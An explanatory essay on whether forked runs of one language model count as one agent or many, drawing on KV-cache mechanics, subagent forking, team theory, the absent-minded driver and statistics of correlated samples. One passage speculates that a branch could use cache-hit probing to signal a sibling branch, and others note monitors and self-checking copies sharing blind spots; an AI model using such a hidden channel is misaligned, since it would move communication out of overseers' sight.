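# Are forked runs of one AI model one agent or many?

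## What do the branches share when a model's run is forked?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A run, or instance, is one continuous execution of the model on a growing text. Forking a run means copying it partway through so that two or more branches continue separately from the same opening text, called the shared prefix. Developers fork runs to try several solutions to one problem, to hand parts of a job to helpers that already have the background, or to collect sets of attempts for training. Every branch uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns text into predictions. Whether the branches count as one agent or many affects how much evidence their agreement provides and whether a monitor that watches each branch alone will miss something. The answer depends first on what the branches inherit from the original run and what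 can pass between them afterwards.

### How a run produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its context is all the text it can attend to at a given moment of a run. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes this as the model's "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training.

An agent, meaning a model that works through a task by calling tools, builds up its context piece by piece. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual loop in *Capture the lifecycle*. A program around the model keeps the standing instructions, the user's requests, the model's outputs and the results of tool calls in an ordered list of messages. For each call to the model, the program joins these messages into one text, then adds whatever the model returns to the list. In the coding-agent workloads they traced,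 a single request took between 3 and 127 calls, and a context could reach 258,000 tokens.

At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, which is called sampling. The new token joins the context and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them:

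$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

### What the KV cache stores

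To predict the next token, a model has to process all the earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to calculate a weight for each earlier token, then takes a weighted average of the values. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the key and value at position 500 depend only on tokens 1 to 500. They don't change as the text grows, so serving software keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache.

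When a run forks, the server can keep one copy of the prefix's keys and values for all the branches. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that, for a small model on one graphics card, at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit in the spare memory if each keeps its own copy. If 90% of every request is a common prefix stored once, the limit rises to 139, before allowing for overheads. Providers also charge much less for cached text, which is one reason forking has become common.

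Branches can share stored results only where their prefixes match exactly. OpenAI's developer documentation says the prefix contains a hidden system message, the definitions of the available tools, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. A change at any point makes the stored results after it unusable, since each depends on everything before it. A developer who gives one branch a different list of tools therefore loses nearly all of the cache for that branch, even if the conversation is identical.

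*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the cache holds "no information" beyond the text it came from. For a fixed model and deterministic software, the text completely determines the cache, and the entries for the prefix are the same whether or not more text follows. A run that loads them and continues from the right position therefore attends to the same numbers as a run that processes everything from scratch. In Zhang's test on a small Qwen model, all 24 tokens generated from a loaded cache matched those from a fresh computation, and the scores for the next token differed by at most 0.02. Since sharing a cache only saves computation, two runs of a model on different continents, each given the same prefix as plain text, are related in the same way as two branches that use one block of memory, through their common text and weights.

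Some newer models store more than keys and values. Kimi K3 also has layers that compress earlier text into a running state, and *WavePP* (2026) describes how servers save checkpoints of that state at some points in the prefix. A server can resume only at a point where it has both the keys and values and a checkpoint. The running state is also computed from the text, so Zhang's argument still applies.

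"The same result" needs a qualification, because computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and reusing a cache can change the order. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide between them, and all the later text may then differ. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often this happens over 80 tool-using episodes, at temperature 0 and with requests served one at a time. Without cache reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse, 37.4% of episodes differed from the recomputed version for a Qwen model with 16-bit weights, and 82.5% did when the weights were compressed to a coarser four-bit form. On a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.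 *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that switching the cache on changed the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three model families.

These differences act like a little extra randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to one prompt about Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order in which it added numbers. No content leaked from one request to another, and after the lab rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same.

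### Independence after the fork

Call the prefix $c$ and the continuations $y_1$ to $y_N$. Under ordinary sampling,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid c)$$

Each factor is a product over the tokens of one branch, and each token depends only on $c$ and that branch's earlier tokens. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* as drawing $n$ times with different random seeds, so that "samples do not condition on one another". Suppose a prefix gives the model a 70% chance of choosing one software library and a 30% chance of choosing another. Two branches then have a 49% chance of both choosing the first, a 9% chance of both choosing the second, and a 42% chance of choosing differently.

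Branches are independent given the prefix, but someone who does not know which choice the prefix favors can still learn about one branch by watching another. If the probability of choosing the first library is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, then seeing one branch choose it raises the estimate for the next branch from 50% to 82%. Branches that never communicate can therefore make correlated errors. Independent branches also need not differ. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that if the model is deterministic at a prefix, its branches coincide.

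Some methods deliberately make the branches depend on one another. Troshin and colleagues also tested prompts that ask for several answers in one pass, or one after another with the earlier answers in view, and these produced more varied wording than separate draws did. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2025) describes each ordinary parallel sample as "ignorant of the other rollouts". Its method, Bridge, adds 2.8 to 5.1% more parameters, which let branches attend to one another during generation, so the next token in any branch depends on what all of them have written. The paper also cites Hogwild! Inference and Group Think, in which parallel runs read each other's caches while writing, so the caches carry messages between them. In an ordinary fork, the branches share only the part before the fork, and each branch uses its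 new keys and values only for its own continuation.

The cache might still leak a little information between branches. OpenAI warns of "cache-hit probing", in which someone submits guesses at another user's prompt and checks the cache figures to learn whether that text has already been processed. A branch that could see its own usage figures might in principle use the same method to test guesses about a sibling branch, though this would be a slow way to communicate.

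### Five arrangements, from a little shared text to a lot

The same formula covers several practices, which differ in how much text the branches share and in what happens to the results.

| Arrangement | Text in common | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs of one task prompt | Instructions and task | Each stands alone |
| Best-of-n sampling | The same prompt | A scorer keeps the answer it prefers |
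| Rollout group in reinforcement learning | The same prompt | Training compares their rewards |
| Tree search | The prompt and part of an attempt | The search compares endings, or extends the better branches |
| Subagents forked late in a session | The whole session so far | Each reports back to the parent run |

In the first three rows, the shared text usually ends before the model has written anything, but it can still be long. *TyphoonMLA* (2025) notes that system prompts alone can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A rollout group differs from best-of-n mainly in what happens after the attempts are generated. In the widely used method GRPO, each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6.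 The other attempts in a group therefore affect how an attempt is used in training, even though they had no effect on its content.

In tree search, the fork happens partway through the model's own work. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common scheme. The sampler first produces $M$ complete attempts, then picks $N$ random points within each and generates a new ending from every point, for $M(N+1)$ attempts in all. A random point falls about halfway through on average, so a new ending takes roughly half the compute of a full attempt. With four initial attempts and two branch points in each, training gets 12 attempts for about the compute of 8. Two branches from the same point share the reasoning and tool results before that point, including any mistakes.

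Branches share the most when a run forks late. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, the median call to the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and 875 new input tokens. If a run forked at such a point and each branch received 875 tokens of new instructions, the branches would share more than 99% of their context. That shared text includes files already read and options already rejected, and perhaps traces of decisions that the model never wrote down.

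Several agent products offer this kind of fork. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a fork in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, receives the parent's system prompt, tools, model and full message history, and returns only its final result to the parent. Since version 2.1.302, the model can start forks on its own by default. A fresh subagent instead starts from a written brief and does not see the parent's conversation, though it may receive the project's standing instruction files. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers the same choice through a setting that can be "isolated" or "fork".

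### A worked fork

Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* shows the basic pattern, with one identical prefix and a different directive at the end of each branch. An invented session makes it concrete. The text before the fork reads:

> The task is to fix the date parser, which rejects 29 February, without renaming any public function. I opened parser.py and found that line 40 assumes every year has 365 days. I corrected that line. I still need to do the tests and check the code that calls the parser.

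The first branch contains all of that, followed by:

> Your part is to write the tests. I added cases for 2024, 2000 and 1900. The 1900 case fails because the corrected line treats 1900 as a leap year.

The second branch contains the same opening, followed by:

> Your part: check the callers. Found two, report.py and billing.py. The second has its own copy of the 365-day rule.

Both branches inherited the ban on renaming and the diagnosis of line 40, so neither needed a briefing. But only the first branch found the fault with 1900, and only the second found the duplicate rule in billing.py. Each finding can reach the other branch only as new text, through the parent, a direct message or a file that both can open.

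The random draws and the instructions make the branches differ from the first new token onward. Tool results then add to the differences, but they can also remove them. If both branches work in the same folder, the second sees the first's edit when it opens the file, and the product formula no longer holds for their whole histories. Claude Code can prevent this by giving a fork its own copy of the repository. It also has a messaging tool that lets subagents write to one another by name.

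Permissions can also differ between branches. A subagent in Claude Code acts within its own permission settings, and Anthropic specifies that no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. A user can also open one fork and redirect it while the others continue.

Memory is the last thing the branches stop sharing. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript in its own file, and when a run's context window fills up, it compacts the context by replacing older messages with a summary. Each run is compacted separately, and compacting the parent's context doesn't change the subagents' transcripts. Two branches that began with the same 119,000 tokens may eventually hold different summaries of them.

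## What would make forked runs one agent, and what would make them many?

The two branches that worked on the date parser started from the same point, but each soon had information the other lacked. At least six features might decide whether they were one agent, and the number of agents depends on which feature we use.

| Feature that would make them one agent | Count for the parser branches | Difficulty |
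|---|---|---|
| Same weights | One | Merges them with every stranger's conversation on that model |
| Same context | Two, from the first differing token | A single random word can split an agent |
| Same goal | One | Any two people who want the same thing would be one agent |
| One plan | One, as far as the plan reaches | The plan did not cover the fault with 1900 |
| Ability to correct each other | Two, unless messages or shared files connect them | Colleagues who correct each other are still separate people |
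| One party answerable for the result | One, if the parent run reports to the user | An employer answers for many employees |

Many unrelated conversations run on identical weights. The context changes with every token even in a run that never forks, so if an agent needed an unchanging context, no agent would last longer than one token. The other four features concern what the branches are trying to achieve and how they can work together. Economists define two of them precisely, the common goal and the common plan.

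### One payoff, divided information

In economics, a team is a group whose members want the same thing but may know different things. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, adds that the members have common beliefs and control different decisions. He had worked on the theory with Jacob Marschak since the 1950s, and an early draft survives as Marschak and Radner (1958), *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain how a center plans for such a team. It estimates what each member will observe, then tells each one which messages to send and which action to take for every possible observation. If member $i$ observes $y_i$ and follows the rule $\alpha_i$, the center picks the rules that maximize

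$$E\big[u(\alpha_1(y_1),\dots,\alpha_n(y_n),\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the state of the world and $u$ is the payoff, which is the same for everyone.

Suppose two branches have to write dates in the format of a company's old records, which is equally likely to be day-first or month-first. Only the first branch opens a file that shows the format. The team scores 1 if both branches get it right and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the second branch has to guess, so the team averages 1/2. A single message would raise the average to 1, the same as one agent doing both parts. The difference of 1/2 measures how far the two branches fall short of being one agent on this job, and having identical weights and goals doesn't reduce it.

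### The absent-minded driver

Team theory starts with several members, while a related theory starts with a single player who can forget. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second highway exit to get home. Home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one the driver can't remember whether he has already passed another.

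Since he can't tell the exits apart, any plan he makes beforehand must treat them the same way. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his average payoff is

$$V(p) = 0\cdot(1-p) + 4\cdot p(1-p) + 1\cdot p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where he earns 4/3 on average. In nine typical trips he takes the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times, for a total payoff of 12.

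The problem arises when he reconsiders his plan on the road. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so at any exit he thinks there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first. If he assumes that his decision now will also govern any later exit, he does best to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19 on average, less than the original plan.

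He has no such reason to revise if he treats only his current choice as open and expects to follow the old plan at the other exit. Exiting now earns 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. Continuing earns an average of 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which also averages 1.6 once weighted by the probability of being at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning appealing and did not choose between them, though they thought it obvious that the driver should commit to the best advance plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* instead recommends describing decision problems so that no two decision points on one path look the same to the player.

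### How far branches resemble the driver

Branches that face the same choice with identical contexts draw independently from the same probabilities, much as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver makes a new random choice at every exit. Choosing the probability $p$ at the bar before the trip corresponds to choosing one policy for all the branches before the fork. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the "player" is an organization of many agents with the same interests. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to software in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They write that when users run the same source code in several places, it can be useful to treat all the copies as a single agent, even though the copies have different information.

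The absent-minded driver reaches the second exit only if he passed the first, whereas forked branches normally all run regardless of what any one of them does. This difference changes the beliefs involved, since each of two parallel branches would think it equally likely to be either one. It doesn't change the structure of the problem, because a decision tree can place one branch's choice after the other's and hide the earlier choice from the second branch.

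Giving the branches different directives makes a bigger difference. If one branch is told to write tests and another to check callers, their inputs differ, so a single policy can send them to different work without any randomness. More generally, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one, unless a player can meet two indistinguishable decision points on one path.

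The comparison is weakest at the planning stage. At the bar, the driver chooses the probability that suits his whole trip. A model's 70% preference for one software library comes from its training and the text so far, and perhaps nobody considered what would happen if five branches all drew from it. The theory gives the best common policy for a set of branches, but it provides no evidence that real branches follow that policy.

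### Planning ahead and choosing from inside

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer answered, for exact copies, whether a branch that reasons for itself would abandon a good common plan, and Tewolde and colleagues restate the result. The proof compares the best advance plan with two ways of choosing at a decision point. A causal reasoner asks what would happen if it changed only its present move. An evidential reasoner assumes that any change it makes now also happens at every point it can't distinguish from this one. The proof pairs each reasoner with its own way of forming beliefs. The causal reasoner weights each decision point by how often the player visits it, while the evidential reasoner weights whole histories by how likely they are.

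With these pairings, the best advance plan is stable for an evidential reasoner, and any policy stable for an evidential reasoner is also stable for a causal one. For the driver, the evidential calculation gives $V(p)$ again, so he keeps to 2/3.

The converse fails. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left, middle or right at one kind of point, which it may visit twice without knowing it, and X or Y at another. If $l$, $r$ and $x$ are the probabilities of left, right and X, the average payoff is

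$$U = 5\,l\,r\,x + r(1-x)$$

Always choosing middle and X earns nothing, but a causal reasoner has no reason to change, because the payoff of 5 requires both a left and a right, and it can change only one move. An evidential reasoner would escape from that policy but can get stuck at always choosing right and Y, which earns 1. The best plan is to toss a coin between left and right and then choose X, which earns 5/4 on average. To switch to that plan from right and Y, the player has to change its policy at both kinds of decision point at once.

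So reasoning from inside needn't spoil a good plan, but it can't be relied on to find one. Tewolde and colleagues show that the causally stable policies are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, which gradient methods search for. Training could therefore also leave a set of copies with a poor common policy that no single copy has a reason to abandon. A later paper, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), favors planning and argues that AI and team agents should judge an action by its effect on the expected payoff as calculated before the game began.

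Forked branches with different directives are not exact copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, model looser relationships with a dependence function, which gives another agent's probability of an action in terms of one's own. For an exact copy, $F(p) = p$. If a drug makes the copy choose between two options at random a fifth of the time, $F(p) = 0.8p + 0.1$. They prove that when these functions are differentiable, a causal reasoner can hold beliefs about where it is that make every best advance plan stable. When the functions jump, in some cases no reasonable beliefs make those plans stable. Sampling at temperature 0 produces such a jump, because the model's chance of picking the first of two options goes from 0 to 1 as its preference for that option crosses 50%.

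### Identical members of a team

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers the same problem for a team. Two identical self-driving taxis have to serve two groups, one going home and the other going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same group. When both taxis must follow the same policy, the best they can do is toss a coin each, which earns 1.5 on average.

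If identical players follow a common policy, and no small change made by all of them together can improve it, then no single player can improve the result by changing alone, however large the change. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and let all the players shift a tiny probability toward that action. The chance that two or more of them switch is then negligible compared with the chance that exactly one does, so the average payoff rises. This contradicts the assumption that no small common change helps.

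This stability covers only changes by a single player. The paper also proves that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, such an optimum withstands small changes by several players at once if and only if it involves no randomness. The coin-tossing taxis' policy does not withstand them, since the team gains if one taxi becomes slightly more likely to choose home and the other slightly more likely to choose work. In random test games with two to five players, the best common policy found was unstable in this way in 36 to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

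As Emmons and colleagues note, a game with one forgetful player can also be read as a game with many players who all use the same policy. Both readings have the same equations, so we can't use the equations to tell how many agents there are. The readings differ in which changes they allow. If there is only one player, any change to its policy applies everywhere at once, but separate players can change their policies independently. Forked runs can change in both ways. A developer who edits the prefix changes every future branch, and a user who corrects one branch changes only that branch.

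### Joint plans and group positions

Philosophers have asked what people need, besides a common payoff, to act together. On Michael Bratman's account, developed in the early 1990s and later in *Shared Agency* (2014), two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, and that they do so because of both their intentions and by following plans that fit together. Both must also know all this. If one insists on painting the whole house red and the other insists on blue, their plans don't fit, even though both want the house painted. Bratman's related account of cooperation also requires each participant to respond to what the other does.

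Bratman's conditions for shared intention distinguish practices that look identical in the formulas. Best-of-n samples have the same goal, but normally nothing in one sample's context mentions the others, so they have no joint plan. A forked subagent whose directive begins "Your part is" at least has text about a common job, but it can respond to another branch only if there is some channel between them. Branches that meet all of Bratman's conditions are several agents acting together, because his account builds shared intention out of the intentions of separate participants.

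Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group needs to have a reasonably coherent set of beliefs and goals and to act on them. Simple voting can't guarantee that coherence. Suppose three branches review a patch that should go out only if both the parser and the code that calls it are correct.

| | Parser correct? | Callers correct? | Release? |
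|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Branch 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Branch 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each branch is consistent, but the majority votes accept both conditions for release and reject the release itself. A parent run could avoid this by taking votes only on the two conditions and deriving the release decision from the results. It would then release the patch even though two of the three branches opposed it. If the group has a coherent position, that position belongs to the branches, parent and voting rule together, because without a parent there are only three separate opinions.

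List and Pettit also consider a group fit to be held responsible when it can judge its options and control which one it takes. Such a group, like a company, can be held responsible as a unit while its members remain separate agents. Showing that forked runs meet this standard would therefore establish whom to hold responsible, but not how many decision-makers there are.

### Which unit a user addresses

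All of this assumes that a language model has goals and beliefs in some sense. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leave open whether models have genuine minds. He argues that the quasi-agent a user talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation thread, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, there is one quasi-agent before a fork and one for each continuing thread after it. This count fits how users interact with the branches, since a message to one branch reaches only that branch. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and sidesteps the more interesting question of what people are interacting with. That objection matters less here, because counting branches depends mostly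 on the mechanics.

Asking the branches whether they are one agent or many would not settle the question, because their answers depend partly on their instructions. *The Artificial Self* reports that models can identify with a single run, a persona or a whole model family, and that telling a model which of these it is can change its actions as much as giving it different goals. So a prefix that describes the branches as one agent may also make them act more like one.

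### The case for one and the case for many

The case for one agent is strongest at the moment of the fork. The branches then share a policy and, if they work for the same user on the same job, a payoff, so they have no conflicting interests to bargain over. Someone who wants to improve their joint result should change the policy for all of them together, because changing one at a time can leave a bad plan in place. This reasoning doesn't merge every conversation on the same model. Two strangers' sessions share the weights but have no joint result, so nobody has a reason to plan for them as a unit. Even branches don't always share a payoff. In a GRPO rollout group, the advantages add up to zero, so attempts that each aimed for a high advantage would be rivals.

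The case for many agents gets stronger as the branches work. A person who discovers the fault with 1900 in the morning can use that knowledge in the afternoon, but if one branch discovers it, the branch checking the callers can't use it until someone passes it on. The common policy determines how the model would respond to each finding, but it doesn't give either branch the other's findings. In the date-format example, this halved the payoff. Branches can also edit the same file in incompatible ways even when each follows the plan correctly.

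A defender of "one" can answer that messages fix this, and they do, to the extent that they arrive in time and the receiving branch acts on them. So the number of agents depends on the decision in question. The parser branches were effectively one agent for keeping the names of public functions, because the prefix contained everything they needed for that. They were two agents for judging whether the patch was ready to release, and neither had enough information to decide until they reported to the parent.

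## How independent are answers sampled from the same context?

Branches sample their tokens independently after a fork, but they often fail together. This is because they share a prefix, and the chance of success is high after some prefixes and low after others. How strongly their results are correlated depends on where the fork occurs.

### Correlation and the position of the fork

Let $q(h)$ be the chance that a branch succeeds after prefix $h$. The model samples the prefix too, so $h$ varies from attempt to attempt, and $p$ is the average of $q(h)$ over all the prefixes that might come up. Two branches from the same prefix both succeed with probability $q(h)^2$, which averages $E[q(h)^2]$ over prefixes. If the branches were independent overall, the figure would be $p^2$. The difference between the two is the variance of $q(h)$. Dividing it by $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single yes-or-no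 result, gives the correlation between the branches:

$$r = \frac{E[q(h)^2]-p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q(h))}{p(1-p)}$$

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this formula for repeated attempts at benchmark problems. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) applies a more general version to branches that share a sampled piece of reasoning.

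A later fork can't lower the correlation. Suppose $h'$ is $h$ plus some further tokens. Averaged over those tokens, $q(h')$ equals $q(h)$, so the variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(q(h')) = \mathrm{Var}(q(h)) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(q(h') \mid h)\big]$$

The last term is never negative, and $p$ stays the same. The correlation therefore stays constant while the model writes text that doesn't affect its chances, and rises when the model makes a choice that does. This holds if the position of the fork is fixed in advance or depends only on the text before it.

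For example, suppose a model is equally likely to choose a good approach, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a bad one, which succeeds 10% of the time. After that choice, $q(h)$ has a variance of 0.16, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, so $r$ is 0.64. Suppose a later step then settles the outcome 80% of the time, guaranteeing success after the good approach and failure after the bad one. The other 20% of the time, it leaves even odds of success. The table compares eight branches forked at different points. In every row, a single branch succeeds half the time.

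| Position of the fork | Correlation $r$ | Effective sample size | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice of approach | 0 | 8 | 99.6% |
| After the choice | 0.64 | 1.5 | 78.5% |
| After the later step | 0.80 | 1.2 | 59.9% |
| At the very end | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The effective sample size comes from survey statistics, where people from one household tend to give similar answers. The average of $N$ results with correlation $r$ has a variance of $p(1-p)[1+(N-1)r]/N$. It is as precise as an average of this many independent results:

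$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/r$. Even a million branches forked after the choice of approach are worth only 1.56 independent ones for estimating how often the model succeeds. Extra samples quickly add less at much lower correlations too. Bay and Yearick calculate that when $r$ is 0.1, the tenth draw adds about 25% of an independent sample and the hundredth adds less than 1%.

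The formula for effective sample size is exact only for averages. It underestimates the chance that at least one of eight branches forked after the choice succeeds. Their effective sample size is 1.5, and 1.5 independent attempts would produce a success only about 64% of the time. Extra branches keep helping here because even the bad approach sometimes works, but it would take 46 branches forked after the choice to match eight forked before it.

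### Branches of a search tree

In tree search, two complete attempts, or leaves, share everything up to their last common node, so their correlation is the value of $r$ at that node. The earlier a pair separated, the less correlated it is. Bay and Yearick show that the formula for effective sample size still works if $r$ is the average correlation over all pairs.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a small tree of this kind for reinforcement learning. The model makes four attempts at a prompt, and the software forks each one at a single point into two new continuations, which gives 12 leaves. Of the 66 pairs of leaves, 12 share a fork and 54 share only the prompt. If every fork came just after the choice of approach in the example above, the average correlation would be 0.12, and the 12 leaves would be equivalent to 5.3 independent attempts. With forks about halfway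 through, generating the tree takes roughly as much computation as eight independent attempts, so the tree gives a better estimate than those eight only if the correlation between leaves that share a fork is below 0.25.

*TreeRL* (2025) calculates that its tree search produces 4/3 to 12/5 times as many leaves as separate sampling for the same number of tokens. That gain has to be weighed against the correlation between the leaves.

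Training also uses the leaves for a purpose where correlation helps. If two branches take different next steps from the same prefix, the quality of the prefix affects both results and largely cancels out of the comparison. The variance of the difference between two results with the same average is $2p(1-p)(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.64 makes it 64% smaller. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* takes advantage of this when it calculates how strongly to reinforce each segment of text:

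$$A = \frac{(V-\bar V)+(V-\mu)}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here $V$ is the average reward of the $L$ leaves below the segment, $\bar V$ is the average for the whole tree, and $\mu$ is the average for the segment and its siblings. The second difference compares only continuations of the same prefix.

Runs forked just before a decisive step can take that step differently, while runs forked just after it share its result. Several methods therefore fork at the tokens where the model was least certain. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that these tokens cluster in short stretches of text, so the search uses its sampling budget to redo one passage. The paper instead measures uncertainty sentence by sentence, to spread the forks more widely.

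### Correlation across tasks

The prefix also includes the task. Some problems are harder than others, so $q(h)$ varies across a benchmark, and attempts at the same problem are correlated even when they fork before the model has written anything.

Bay and Yearick measured this separately from any correlation between attempts at a single problem. They used published logs in which two Llama 3 models had tried each problem from two mathematics benchmarks 10,000 times. Across problems, the correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent results, and trying more problems would have helped far more. Another log had 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, repeated in five sessions. The success rate on each problem varied between sessions barely more than it would by chance, which put the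 correlation within a problem at about 0.0007. So the attempts at any one problem were independent, as the product formula implies, and the joint failures came from the hard problems.

A fork partway through an attempt adds correlation within the problem. If the correlation across problems is 0.4 and the fork contributes 0.64, Bay and Yearick's formula gives a combined correlation of $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.64$, or about 0.78. This is only an illustration, because neither Bay and Yearick nor Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured real branches that forked midway.

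In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of up to 30 agents, and most teams consisted of copies of one model. They write that independent sampling has zero correlation "by construction", referring to repeated answers to one question. Across questions, they measured correlations of 0.957 and 0.923 on two multiple-choice benchmarks for copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had not yet seen one another's answers. At those correlations, 30 copies are equivalent to less than 1.1 independent voters.

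Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, also tested copies by having each of seven open-weight models judge ten times whether a proposed answer agreed with a reference answer. On a balanced set of items, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. This matters for any system in which copies of a model check one another's work.

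By contrast, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, so mixing suppliers didn't guarantee independence. When the judges reasoned before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456.

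| Study | Voters | Correlation across items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 30 copies of one model, before communicating | 0.92 to 0.96 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Zhang and Martinez | 10 ratings by one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Bay and Yearick | 10,000 attempts by one model | 0.41 to 0.61 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe | Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 to 0.48 | At most 2.1 to 2.3 |

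These rows can't be used to rank the models, because the correlation depends heavily on the test. A set of equally hard questions would give a value near zero, and a mix of very easy and very hard ones would give a value near one. The correlation also depends on temperature. Bertalanič and Fortuna sampled at 0.4, which makes a model repeat itself more than at 1, the setting used for Claude Haiku 4.5. The last row also measures something slightly different: whether each answer matched the model's most common one, right or wrong.

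Bertalanič and Fortuna's study includes a fairer comparison of copies with different models. They ran debates among teams of Qwen copies and among teams made up equally of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. With mixed teams, the estimated limit on the effective number of different answers rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on one multiple-choice benchmark and from 1.7 to 2.9 on word problems. Even a large mixed team therefore gave the equivalent of only two or three different answers.

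### What a vote or a unanimous answer is worth

Majority voting works well when voters are usually right and their errors are independent. Suppose that in the earlier example with two approaches, the model now chooses the good one 70% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds 66% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, a majority of 25 independent attempts would be right about 95% of the time, and larger groups would come close to certainty. A majority of 25 branches that all inherited one approach is right only 70% of the time, because the result depends on which approach the prefix took, and adding more branches doesn't change that.

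The difference is even greater when all eight answers agree. The shared answer is right 99.5% of the time if the attempts are independent, but 70% of the time if they are branches with a common approach, because such branches are as likely to agree when the approach leads to a wrong answer as when it leads to a right one.

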